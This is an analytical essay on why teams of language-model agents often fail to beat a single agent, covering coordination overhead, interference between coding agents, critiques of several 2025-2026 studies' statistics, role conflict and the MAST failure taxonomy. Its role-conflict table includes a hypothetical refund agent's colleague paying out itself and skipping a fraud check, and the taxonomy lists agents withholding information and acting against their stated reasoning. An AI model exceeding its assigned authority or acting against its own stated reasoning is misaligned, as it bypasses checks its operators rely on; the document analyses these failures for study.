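The researchers also tested how far good evidence spreads by giving one-eighth of the agents in each group a crop that clearly identified the flag. This improved accuracy by 40% in groups of 8 but only by about 17% in groups of 128.

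Listening to others can help in this game, because they have seen parts of the flag that an agent hasn't. When eight agents could all see one another's guesses, instructions to rely more on those guesses raised accuracy from 54% to 81%. When 16 agents exchanged messages in pairs, accuracy was highest with moderately strong instructions of this kind. It fell with the strongest instructions, because agents relied too much on any mistaken agents they had heard from.

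## Coordination cost: work that does not divide

Agents that vote on a question each answer the whole question, but agents that divide a task use turns, tokens and time to brief one another, wait and merge results. They also lose context whenever one agent passes on only a summary of what it found. The third premise of the case for adding agents is that these coordination costs stay below the gain from dividing the work.

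### How an extra agent can slow the work

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, limits how much faster a job can go when several processors share it. If a fraction p of the work can run in parallel and the rest has to happen in sequence, n processors speed up the job by a factor of at most

1 / ((1 − p) + p/n).

If p is 80%, the sequential 20% takes the same time however many agents join, so the team can never be more than five times as fast as one agent. Under this law alone, an extra agent always helps a little. But suppose each agent after the first also adds a fraction c of the original time, because the others have to brief it and read its messages. The speedup is then

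1 / ((1 − p) + p/n + c(n − 1)).

The table shows the speedup when p is 80%. In the last column, each pair of agents adds a coordination cost, as in Brooks's law.

| Agents | No coordination cost | 2% per extra agent | 2% per pair of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 16 | 4.0 | 1.8 | 0.4 |

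With a coordination overhead of 2% per extra agent, speed peaks at about six agents, when the team is 2.3 times as fast as one agent. It falls to 1.8 times at sixteen agents, and at forty the team is no faster than a single agent. In general, speed peaks near √(p/c) agents, and the gain disappears at p/c agents. The formula is a rearrangement of Gunther's universal scalability law, which *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* recommends for future tests on AI teams.

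More capable agents can make extra teammates less valuable. Suppose developers upgrade every agent to work twice as fast, but messages take as long as before. Each extra agent now adds overhead equal to 4% of the time that one upgraded agent would need alone, so the best team size falls to four or five and the best speedup to 1.9. The upgraded team is still faster than the old one.

The formula describes time, but the same trade-off can affect quality. If a team has a fixed number of tokens, using more of them for messages leaves fewer for the task.

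### Coding teams of one to five agents

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* tested Amdahl's law on teams of up to five copies of a model. The teams wrote a maths library, analysed data or drew an image in code. Each job had twenty subtasks, and the researchers varied how many depended on others. In the most parallel version, 18 subtasks were independent, so the researchers counted 90% of the work as parallel. In the most serial version, 16 depended on one another, and 20% of the work was parallel. Under Amdahl's law, five agents could therefore finish at most 3.6 times as fast as one agent in the first case and 1.2 times as fast in the second.

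The parallel jobs gained the most from extra agents, as the law predicts. But the median speedup across all jobs was only 1.36, even when the researchers assigned the subtasks in advance. When the agents had to divide the work themselves, the median was 0.88, so a typical team was slower than one agent. These teams sent more messages, spent more rounds talking without finishing anything, and clashed over shared files. As they grew, they used more tokens but got no faster.

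Assigning work in advance has a drawback too, because the other agents have to wait for a slow one. The slowest agent typically finished a round 2.6 seconds after the average in teams with assigned work, but only 1.4 seconds after it in teams that divided the work themselves, because faster agents could pick up unfinished subtasks.

On the most serial jobs, teams with assigned work were on average 1.13 times as fast as one agent but used 5.83 times as many tokens.

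In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had teams of one to 32 agents build web applications, such as an online shop and a library system. Token use per agent was lowest at about eight agents for seven of the eight applications and at six for the other. Total token use kept rising as the team grew, so the low point at eight doesn't make it the best team size. For example, if one agent used 100,000 tokens and a team of eight used 400,000, use per agent would halve but total use would quadruple. This part of the study did not measure the quality of the applications or how quickly the teams built them.

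### Financial analysis and Minecraft

Kim and colleagues compared single agents with four team layouts on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each team had three agents, and some layouts added an orchestrator. Every layout used the same prompts and tools. One model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks, which left 260 configurations. The table gives averages across models and each team's change relative to the single agent's score.

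| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team layout | Worst team layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (questions for a junior analyst) | 34.9% | Centralised, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (research across websites) | 31.8% | Decentralised, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
| WorkBench (office tasks with 16 tools) | 62.9% | Decentralised, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | Independent, +1.7% | Centralised, −19.2% |
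| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

On average, teams scored 0.3% below single agents, but this figure depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. Without the finance questions, teams would average about 15% below single agents, and without Minecraft they would average about 10% above.

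Examples from the two extremes suggest why the results differ so much. In one Minecraft task, a single agent had to make a wall from diorite, a kind of stone. It took three turns to look up the recipe, move six blocks of diorite onto the crafting grid and craft the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. Looking up the recipe was instant and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the crafting was worth assigning. The team still had to exchange messages about all three jobs.

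Each agent had substantial work to do on the finance questions. One could read news and regulatory material, another could read a company's official filings, and a third could assess the effect on the company's operations. The orchestrator then combined their findings. A single agent tended to run one search after another and cover less material.

Kim and colleagues picked these examples to illustrate their explanation, so the examples don't prove that needless division caused the whole loss in Minecraft. But the explanation fits the results better than task difficulty does. The finance questions were harder for single agents than the Minecraft tasks, yet using a team helped only with the finance questions.

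The paper describes the computing budgets as matched, with an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, but other figures in it don't fit this description. Across all benchmarks, single agents succeeded 46.6% of the time and centralised teams 46.3%. Single agents had about three times as many successes per token, so the teams must have used about three times as many tokens. The step limits were also unequal. A single agent could take at most 10 steps, while the three workers in a centralised team could take up to 45 between them. If the teams had more computing, this may account for part of their gain on the finance questions, and it makes their losses in Minecraft more striking.

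### What the overhead and error figures count

Kim and colleagues report that a centralised team has a coordination overhead of 285%, meaning that it takes 285% more turns than a single agent (27.7 instead of 7.2, on average). The extra turns include ones in which agents do useful work. If three agents each read a different company report, the turns they spend reading count towards the overhead just as much as turns spent discussing who should read what.

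The paper's best-known figure is that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralised teams. These numbers estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the agents' records, rather than how many more tasks fail. Teams failed about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. A 17-fold increase would have been impossible, since single agents already failed on 53% of tasks. Kim and colleagues' January 2026 summary doesn't make this distinction and describes the 17.2 figure as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result.

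The poor results of the independent layout also don't count against majority voting, since that layout doesn't take a vote.

The paper describes redundancy in its methods as the average similarity in meaning between the agents' outputs, but in its results as the share of subtasks that more than one agent performed. These can differ a lot, because agents that analyse different companies may write very similar reports without duplicating any work. The reported values, between 0.41 and 0.50 for the four team layouts, therefore don't show that teams did nearly half of their work twice.

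Coordination also prevented some errors. Single agents overlooked information from earlier in the task in 16% to 25% of cases, while centralised teams did so in 8%, apparently because the orchestrator brought the findings together. Hybrid teams show that more coordination isn't always better. They had misunderstood messages, conflicting assignments and similar failures in 12.4% of cases, compared with 1.8% for centralised teams.

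### Larger teams and stronger members

Team size barely varied in the 260 configurations, so Kim and colleagues ran a separate test with one, three, five, seven and nine agents. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, performance peaked at seven agents and then fell. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, decentralised teams peaked with fewer agents, and centralised teams gained little beyond five. These results fit the idea that a more capable agent benefits less from teammates, but two models from one company are too few to establish it.

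They also conflict with the researchers' prediction that, if the total computing budget is fixed, teams of more than three or four agents will have too little left for reasoning. The prediction relies on a formula based on the number of turns that teams took, which gives 157 turns for a team of ten. But the researchers derived the formula by comparing different layouts, not by enlarging the same team, and the Flash teams were still improving at seven agents.

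Another test mixed strong and weak models on BrowseComp-Plus. Centralised teams with mixed models scored 12.6 points lower on average than centralised teams made up entirely of the stronger model. Decentralised mixed teams scored 2 points higher. The Claude teams show how little a stronger member can add:

| Decentralised team | Score |
|---|---|
| One Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 48% |
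| Two Claude Sonnet 4.5 and one Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 45% |
| All Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43% |

The score fell each time a stronger model replaced a weaker one. With 100 tasks, though, differences this small could easily be due to chance. In the same test, the score for Gemini teams rose from 37% with one strong member to 47% with two.

In centralised teams, a weak orchestrator with strong workers did better than a strong orchestrator with weak workers in all three model families. The researchers conclude that the workers' ability matters more than the orchestrator's, but the differences were only two to five points. A team with Sonnet 3.7 as orchestrator and Sonnet 4.5 as workers scored 42%, but the paper gives two scores for the all-Sonnet 4.5 team, 32% in a figure and 43% in a table. It is therefore unclear whether replacing the Sonnet 3.7 orchestrator with Sonnet 4.5 would hurt the team or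 make almost no difference.

### Do extra agents stop helping above 45%?

Kim and colleagues conclude that adding agents tends to make results worse if a single agent already succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. Some effect of this kind is plausible because a better single agent leaves fewer failures for a team to correct, but the statistical evidence for a threshold at 45% is weak.

It comes from a regression, which estimates how much each of 19 factors contributes to a system's score. One factor is the number of agents. Another is an interaction term, which lets the effect of adding agents depend on how well a single agent does. The interaction is negative, so extra agents help less as the single agent's score rises. The threshold is the point where the estimated benefit of more agents reaches zero:

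0.040 / 0.236 = 0.17.

The 0.040 is the effect of agent count when the single-agent score is average, and 0.236 is the strength of the interaction. The result is in standard deviations above the average score, and the researchers convert it to a success rate of about 45%.

But the effect of agent count is too uncertain to support the calculation, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155. Even if the interaction were known exactly, the threshold could be anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it.

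The interaction also weakens under the paper's own checks. In the basic regression, its p-value is 0.004, meaning a pattern this strong would be very unlikely if there were no real effect. But the 260 results come from only six benchmarks, and nine models failing at Minecraft in teams are not nine separate pieces of evidence about which tasks suit teams. The p-value rose to 0.105 when the researchers allowed for this, and to 0.084 when they instead corrected for testing 19 factors at once. Both values are above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

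The paper nevertheless calls the saturation effect its most robust finding, because the single agent's score passes both checks. But the score's own effect is positive, which shows only that all the layouts tend to do better on tasks where a single agent does better. It doesn't show that extra agents become less useful.

One other interaction gives the idea some support. Layouts with higher trace-level error amplification did relatively worse where single agents did well. This result remains significant after adjusting for having only six benchmarks (p = 0.030), but not after correcting for testing 19 factors. Each layout also has just one amplification figure for all benchmarks, and the independent layout's is more than twice as high as any other, so the result may mostly reflect how badly that layout did.

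Several results also contradict a general threshold. OpenAI's models averaged 46.5% alone on the finance questions, just above the threshold, and 79% in centralised teams. On WorkBench, single agents averaged 62.9%, yet decentralised teams did slightly better. On Terminal-Bench, where single agents averaged only 34.4%, three of the four team layouts did worse.

The researchers also tested the threshold on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, and report that its predictions were right in 94% of cases. The published scores reproduce this figure, 15 out of 16, if a team counts as helpful whenever the best of the four layouts beats the single agent. Below the threshold, a team can easily meet this standard, because even if all the layouts were equally good, the best of four team scores would beat one single-agent score more often than not. If the average of the four layouts is used instead,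 the rule is right in 13 cases out of 16.

The cases at or above the threshold are better evidence, since in six of the seven no layout beat the single agent. But each score comes from only 20 tasks and has a margin of error of about 20 points. A single agent that did well on those tasks by chance was more likely both to reach the threshold and to beat the teams.

*Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), the journal version of the study, describes the threshold as "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle". Even as a practical rule, the threshold is not enough on its own, because the choice also depends on whether the task divides into parts worth doing separately.

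The full regression predicts only slightly better than a simple one. It explains 37.3% of the variation in scores it wasn't fitted to, while a version with only model capability, number of tools and number of agents explains 36.0%. The researchers report that the full regression picks the best layout for 87% of held-out configurations, but these come from the same six benchmarks. For three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus, the regression predicted that hybrid teams would do best, with a score of 56%. The hybrid teams scored between 39% and 44%, and a centralised or decentralised team did better for each model.

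### A peak in the middle

Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, looked for the best team size by having one to eight copies of a model discuss a question. The copies had different personalities and areas of expertise. They spoke in turn for three rounds, each reading everything said so far, and the first agent then wrote the final answer. The researchers report that accuracy rises with team size, peaks and then falls, but that teams of small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, only got worse as they grew.

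Larger teams also produce longer conversations, and language models can perform worse on long texts. To separate the effect of team size from that of text length, the researchers added meaningless filler to make the text equally long for every team size. Performance still peaked at an intermediate team size. On abstract algebra, teams built from Qwen2.5-72B scored 60.8% with two agents, 72.5% with four and 64.7% with eight.

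The researchers conclude that coordination overhead causes the decline. Their test shows that length alone isn't the cause, but other explanations remain. A teammate's wrong argument is harder to ignore than filler, so the decline could come from agents talking one another out of right answers. That would be dilution, and it would occur even if messages added no overhead.

The inverted U is less certain than the paper suggests. Each subject had only 17 questions, which the teams answered three times, so the fall from 72.5% to 64.7% is a difference of four answers out of 51. If team size had no effect, the best of the eight sizes would still fall between two and seven agents three times out of four. The researchers also claim the pattern only for teams that match or beat a single agent at two or more sizes, which excludes teams whose scores only fall as they grow.

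Some drops were much larger. With Llama 3.1 70B, going from one agent to eight lowered accuracy in abstract algebra by 27 points. When the same model debated in AutoGen, a widely used framework for agent conversations, its accuracy fell from 75% with five agents to 50% with six. On philosophy questions in the original setup, its accuracy fell and then partly recovered at eight agents, so the curve was closer to a U than to an inverted U.

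A single agent that reasoned step by step matched or beat the best team on abstract algebra, and the teams failed badly on competition maths. A proof is hard to divide among speakers because each step depends on the previous one, and an early mistake spoils the rest. These results come from older models and a very basic form of discussion, so they are weak evidence about the best size for a modern team that divides its work well.

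### One agent in every role

Many teams consist of copies of one model with different instructions. For example, one copy writes a program, another reviews it and a third puts the answer into the required format. In *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked whether a single agent could do just as well by playing each role in turn.

In theory, a single agent can reproduce the work of a team that runs on the same language model. The model's next output depends only on its instructions, the text it has read and chance. If the single agent receives each member's instructions and text in turn, it has the same probability of giving each reply. The same is true of every later step. The argument requires that tools always respond the same way to the same input, and that the order of work depends only on the visible conversation and tool results. The single agent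 must also choose its words by a fixed rule or use the same random numbers as the team.

Keeping work in a single conversation can take less computation than splitting it among agents because of the key-value cache, which stores a model's calculations for text it has already read. Suppose a workflow has ten steps and each adds 1,000 tokens. If every step goes to a separate agent that has to read the whole conversation from the start, the agents process 55,000 tokens in total. A single agent with a cache processes 10,000.

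Xu and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o mini on six benchmarks in programming, maths and question answering. They designed the workflows automatically with an existing program, AFlow, and with their own, OneFlow, which is also built to keep costs down.

| Workflow | Average score, separate agents | Average score, one agent | Total cost, separate agents | Total cost, one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
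| AFlow | 78.9 | 77.7 | $6.28 | $4.09 |
| OneFlow | 79.0 | 79.4 | $2.14 | $1.71 |

With OneFlow, the single agent matched or slightly beat the separate agents on every benchmark. With AFlow, it did worse on four of the six, by up to 3.7 points. One possible reason is that the single agent in the practical version, unlike the theoretical one, sees the whole conversation, including material that a separate agent wouldn't have seen, which can help or distract it.

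The same model averaged 75.3 when it reasoned step by step on its own, about four points less than when separate agents followed either workflow. On these tasks, the gain apparently came from breaking the work into good steps, and giving the steps to separate agents added little. A team that beats a single agent with a plain prompt may do so because of its workflow, so the fairer comparison is with one agent that follows the same workflow.

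The cost savings for GPT-4o mini are estimates, because the researchers couldn't control OpenAI's cache. They also ran Qwen3 8B on their own equipment, where using one agent saved little or no time. With AFlow, one agent took 53.5 seconds per programming problem, compared with 55.0 for separate agents. With OneFlow, one agent was slower, at 4.8 seconds compared with 4.3.

A single agent can't replace every team of identical models. It works through the roles one after another, so it takes longer than a team working in parallel. All the material has to fit into one context window, which may be impossible when each agent on the team reads hundreds of pages. Voting also requires independent answers, and a single agent's earlier answers will probably influence its later ones.

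A single model also cannot reproduce a team of different models. Xu and colleagues tested a workflow combining GPT-4o mini with Claude 3.5 Haiku. It beat the best single-model workflow on two of the six benchmarks, by 0.1 and 0.4 points, tied on one and did worse on three. A program designed this workflow automatically, and they note that a better design might gain more, for example by sending simple tasks to a cheap model and hard ones to a stronger model.

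## Interference: agents that spoil one another's work

Interference occurs when one agent's action undoes, blocks or invalidates another's work. The fourth premise of the case for adding agents is that this does not happen. Interference differs from coordination cost, where agents spend effort working together but damage nothing, and from role conflict, where their duties are unclear or incompatible. Agents with clear duties can still interfere if they act on the same files, databases or servers.

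### Two agents and one price list

Suppose two agents are changing a shop's program, which looks up prices in a database, at the same time. Agent A has to speed up lookups by adding a cache, which keeps a copy of each price the program has already looked up. Agent B has to add a function that changes many prices at once. Both tasks come from *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026). The tasks don't overlap, but the agents' work can still go wrong in several ways.

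The trouble usually starts with a stale read, which means relying on information that has since changed. B opens the program and sees that prices exist only in the database. A then adds the cache. B's work record still contains the old version of the file, and B will rely on that version until it rereads the file or receives an update.

If both agents work in one folder and B saves its whole copy of the file, that older copy overwrites A's version and the cache disappears. Neither agent gets an error message.

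If B adds only its own function, both edits survive. Git, a tool for tracking and merging code changes, can combine them automatically because they affect different lines. But the merged program is wrong because A changed the existing update function to also clear the old price from the cache, while B's new function writes only to the database.

| Step | Price in database | Price in cache | Price the program returns |
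|---|---|---|---|
| A customer looks up an item | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B's function cuts the price to 80 | 80 | 100 | |
| A customer looks up the item again | 80 | 100 | 100 |

Each agent's change works on its own, and only the combination fails.

Developers can stop agents from overwriting each other's work by using locks, which let only one agent use a file at a time. But locks can cause deadlock. If agent A has locked the price file and needs the settings file, while agent B has locked the settings file and needs the price file, each waits for the other and neither finishes.

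In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded a stale read, in which an agent acts on outdated information, on a live group of servers. A faulty update had left three services with a bad software image, the package a service runs from. One agent had to find and repair every affected service, while another had to make a trial copy of one service from that service's current image. The first agent listed the services before the copy existed. The second read the bad image, created the copy from it 1.6 seconds later, and reported success. The first agent then repaired the original three services and also reported success, but the copy still had the bad image. If either agent had finished before the other started, the copy would have had the good image. The agents never changed the same service, so giving each one its own services to change would not have prevented the error.

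### Teams that choose their own work

In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, coding teams that divided the work themselves were usually slower than a single agent, and their members interfered with one another's work. Each team ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. Two agents sometimes wrote to the same file at once, or one replaced a file that a teammate had written earlier. Some agents also started subtasks before the work those subtasks depended on was ready. These problems did not arise when the researchers assigned the subtasks in advance.

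Teams that chose their own work had a median of 19 failed tests, compared with 4 for teams with assigned work, and the difference held for all three models. The researchers counted failures during the work, so the finished programs didn't necessarily have more bugs. The gap reflects poor scheduling as well as interference, because a subtask that an agent starts too early can fail its tests even if no other agent damages it.

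### Two coding agents in one repository

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of agents on 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries. Each agent added one feature in its own copy of the code and could message the other agent. The researchers, who had checked beforehand that the two features were compatible, then merged the changes and ran the tests for both. Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent that added both features.

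In a smaller test, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Success should fall somewhat if each extra agent adds another feature that has to work. If features succeeded independently at the rate implied by the two-agent results, three agents would succeed 57% of the time and four 47%. The actual decline was steeper, though the test covered only 46 tasks.

Messages between agents reduced merge conflicts but did not significantly raise success. Agents often agreed on who would edit which lines without agreeing on how the code should behave. When Khatua and colleagues examined 50 failed runs, they attributed 42% of the failures to an agent not accounting for what its partner had clearly said it was doing. Another 32% came from broken or uncheckable promises, and 26% from poor communication.

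In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026), Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues tested newer models on 155 pairs of requests from different developers. In complementary pairs, the two changes must share an interface, such as a function name and data format. In contradictory pairs, the obvious solutions change the same code in incompatible ways, but another solution satisfies both requests. The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both requests in the 85 pairs it attempted.

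| Arrangement | Contradictory pairs | Complementary pairs |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% |
| Two at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two at once, aware of each other | 26% | 60% |
| Two at once, exchanging messages | 20% | 63% |
| Two at once, exchanging messages and knowing both requests | 56% | 83% |

Six combinations of open-weight models and coding tools showed the same pattern. On average, a single agent satisfied both requests in 60% of contradictory pairs, while two agents working at once did so in 19%.

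A further test shows that weak coding ability wasn't the main problem. When the researchers let the agents use the grading tests while they worked, a single Opus agent with both sets of tests succeeded on 98% of contradictory pairs. Two agents working at once, each with the tests for its own request, succeeded on only 38%.

Agents often read messages too late for the messages to help. Most agents sent messages before they started editing, but they checked for incoming ones mainly at the start and end of a turn. They left about a third of the messages unread and read only 21% to 23% before making their first edit.

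Taking turns prevents simultaneous edits, but the second agent can still undo the first one's work. In pairs with contradictory requests, this happened in 23% of hand-offs. Across both kinds of pair, showing agents the history of earlier edits raised the rate of overwriting from 15% to 30%. Agents often checked their partner's edits against their own request, took them for mistakes and replaced them.

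### How common is interference?

Both benchmarks use tasks chosen because the changes are likely to clash, so they don't measure how often interference happens in ordinary work. Xia and colleagues looked for it in 417 pairs of real changes to Django, a web framework. Agents redid each pair of changes separately, and only one of 834 runs showed interference. The researchers then built tasks in which a scripted change altered a function that the agent's code relied on. Interference occurred in 97% of 108 runs, even though the changes merged cleanly. When the agent first received an accurate message describing the other change, 82% of runs avoided interference.

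The real changes may have clashed so rarely because human developers had already reviewed them and made them compatible. The way the researchers counted interference may also have hidden some clashes. If F_A and F_B are the sets of tests that fail with each change alone, and F_AB is the set that fails with both, the measure counts the tests in

F_AB \ (F_A ∪ F_B),

meaning tests that fail only when the changes are combined. This prevents a bug in one agent's own change from counting as interference, a mistake that had inflated the researchers' first results. But a test of a feature that only A adds will also fail with B's change alone. Taken literally, the formula excludes that test even if the combination breaks A's feature.

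The benefits of a team can outweigh interference. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) compared single agents with teams that built whole programs in a shared folder. On randomly chosen tasks, the GPT teams passed about 1 to 5 percentage points more of the hidden tests, but cost 2.6 to 3.8 times as much.

### Locks and versioned writes

Locks prevent simultaneous changes by making agents wait. A database usually holds a lock for milliseconds, but an agent may hold one for minutes while it reasons. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues tested this on ten pairs of office and server tasks designed to clash. With no control, two agents working at once were about 1.5 times as fast as two working in turn, but only 13% of runs ended correctly. Locks made the results much more accurate, but they caused 0.81 deadlocks per run. They also reduced the speed advantage, so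 that agents working at once were only 1.04 times as fast as agents working in turn.

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had similar trouble with locks when it ran many agents on one project. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that agents held locks too long or forgot to release them, and that twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) still recommends locking before an agent reads when wasted reasoning is a bigger problem than missed collaboration. In the paper's design, an agent that can't get a lock drops the operation instead of waiting.

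With versioned writes, agents don't wait for one another. The system numbers each version of a file or record and rejects an agent's write if the version has changed since the agent read it. The agent then has to redo its work. In tests by Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, a form of this method that restarted the whole task after a clash ran at 0.93 times the speed of working in turn and used 1.83 times as many tokens.

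Versioned writes also require the system to track what each agent has read. *S-Bus* (2026), which applies them to shared text, could observe only 26.1% of reads in one workload. Developers must also decide which changes should block a write. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) distinguishes checking whether information is fresh from checking whether the specific condition behind a write still holds. If a teammate only corrects a comment in the price file, a freshness check may reject B's work, while a check of the condition can accept it.

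An alternative is to tell an agent what has changed and let it repair only the affected part of its work. With this method, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues came within 5% of the accuracy agents achieved by working in turn, at 1.4 times the speed and with 1.15 times as many tokens. However, the system must be able to reverse most actions. It holds back those it can't reverse, such as sending an email, until agents earlier in the order have finished.

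### Separate copies and a single writer

Developers can also give each agent its own copy of the code and merge the changes later. In *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, Geng and Neubig (2026) compared this with a shared folder in which a manager told agents to keep to separate files. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Benchmark | One agent | Team in a shared folder | Team with separate copies |
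|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench (reproducing research papers) | 57.2 | 55.5 | 63.3 |
| Commit0-Lite (building Python libraries) | 53.1 | 56.1 | 59.1 |

On PaperBench, separate copies turned a small loss into a gain, but the team cost about twice as much as one agent and took 15% longer. On Commit0-Lite, the team cost more than four times as much as one agent and took more than twice as long.

Giving each agent a separate copy of the code delays conflicts until the merge. It doesn't prevent the price-list error, where the edits merge cleanly but the program returns the wrong price. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) points out that these agents may still share databases, network ports and outside services.

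*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by Carlini at Anthropic, describes another limit of separate copies. Each of 16 agents had its own copy of the code and locked a task before starting it. This worked while they had many separate failing tests to fix. But when they tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established compiler, for most of the kernel's files and the agents' compiler for a random selection. Different agents then found different bugs, and the finished compiler could build the kernel. Carlini did not run a comparison to measure how much the change helped.

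With a single writer, only one agent changes the shared version, and the others send it their work. This prevents simultaneous writes, but the writer can become a bottleneck. In Geng and Neubig's system, a manager merged all finished work into the main version one piece at a time, which limited the speedup from parallel work. Cursor tried an agent that checked and integrated everyone's work, but Lin reports that it created more bottlenecks than it solved. Cursor instead had planners create tasks and workers complete them. Hundreds of workers could then add changes to the same version with few conflicts, though the company published no controlled comparison.

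A team can also assign a single writer to just the disputed code. In the tests by Mediratta and colleagues, agents that knew both requests usually did this when the requests contradicted each other. Runs that named an owner for the disputed code succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for those that didn't. Naming an owner may not have caused the whole difference, since agents that cooperated well may also have been more likely to name one. In 15% of conversations, one agent did both tasks and the other withdrew, so the team gave up the benefit of working in parallel.

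Even a single writer can break other agents' work. In one run by Lyu, Yin and Zhang, a team was rebuilding a compiler for the programming language Solidity. The main agent added a check that rejected any text string followed by a line break. Every line that imports other code ends this way, so valid programs stopped working. The agent then ran 27 tests but missed the error because they all used one-line programs.

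### Do stronger agents interfere less?

Stronger agents could interfere less because they check their work more. Lyu, Yin and Zhang found that single agents built on newer GPT models tested their programs for longer before stopping. But more checking helps only if it covers the code a change affects. In the study's long team runs, 15 breaks came from edits to code that other features depended on. The agent ran its own tests after 14 of those edits, but none of the tests used an input that the edit had made the program reject. Single agents made this kind of mistake too, so not all of the damage came from teamwork. However, 2 of 30 long team runs ended with a program that wouldn't build, while none of 38 single-agent runs did.

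Stronger agents could also interfere more because they change more code before anyone else sees it. If two agents each edit five files chosen at random from 100, they will edit at least one file in common 23% of the time. If each edits ten files, the chance rises to 67%. The agents editing ten files would have to catch about two-thirds of these overlaps to leave no more unresolved than agents that edit five and catch none.

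Mediratta and colleagues found that, on contradictory pairs, single agents built on open-weight models succeeded between 46% and 71% of the time, depending on the model and coding tool. Two agents working at once kept between 23% and 42% of the single agent's success rate, and that share didn't consistently rise or fall with how well the single agent did. The share also varied with the coding tool, since two GLM 5.3 Flash agents kept 23% with Claude Code and 42% with Codex.

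Lyu, Zhang and colleagues argue that a stronger model would not have avoided the faulty trial copy, because each agent acted correctly on what it could see at the time. But the first agent's final check listed the new copy, which the agent dismissed as outside its task. A more thorough agent might have inspected the copy and found the bad image.

None of these experiments separates the effect of checking more from the effect of changing more at once. A test could use the same model throughout and independently vary how much it may edit between merges and how thoroughly it must check the combined program.

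## Role conflict: unclear duties and authority

The fifth premise of the case for adding agents is that each agent keeps to its duties and authority, and that the whole team knows what these are. A duty is work the agent has to do, and authority is what it may decide or change. Role conflict occurs when duties or authority are unclear or incompatible, or when an agent doesn't keep to them. Suppose a shop has one agent that answers customers and another that issues refunds.

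| Type of role conflict | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents hold the same duty | Both have instructions to settle refund requests | A customer gets the money twice |
| Nobody holds a duty | Neither agent has to check that the goods came back | The shop pays for goods it never receives |
| One agent takes over another's duty | The refund agent is slow, so the customer agent pays out itself | The payment skips the refund agent's fraud check |
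| One agent receives incompatible instructions | One manager wants refunds within an hour, another only after the goods arrive | The agent has to disobey one of them |

A double refund can also have other causes. If a teammate accidentally deletes the record of a payment and the refund agent pays again, that is interference. If one agent works for the shop and another for the customer, they may disagree about whether a refund is due, which is a difference in goals. Both problems can occur even when every agent knows exactly what it may do.

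### Fourteen ways for a team to fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduces MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. The researchers collected traces, which are full records of what agents wrote and did, from seven frameworks for building agent teams. Expert annotators studied 150 traces and derived the categories from the failures they saw. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model then labelled all 1,642 traces, and its agreement with the human experts was 0.77.

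The shares below are percentages of all the failures found, since one trace can contain several.

| Group | Failure mode | Share | Possible with one agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Disobeys the task specification | 11.8% | Yes |
| | Disobeys its role specification | 1.5% | Yes, if it has a set role |
| | Repeats steps | 15.7% | Yes |
| | Loses conversation history | 2.8% | Yes |
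| | Doesn't recognise when to stop | 12.4% | Yes |
| Inter-agent misalignment (32.3%) | Restarts the conversation | 2.2% | Yes |
| | Doesn't ask for clarification | 6.8% | Yes |
| | Drifts off the task | 7.4% | Yes |
| | Withholds information | 0.8% | No |
| | Ignores another agent's input | 1.9% | No |
| | Reasons one way and acts another | 13.2% | Yes |
| Task verification (23.5%) | Ends too early | 6.2% | Yes |
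| | Checks too little or not at all | 8.2% | Yes |
| | Checks incorrectly | 9.1% | Yes |

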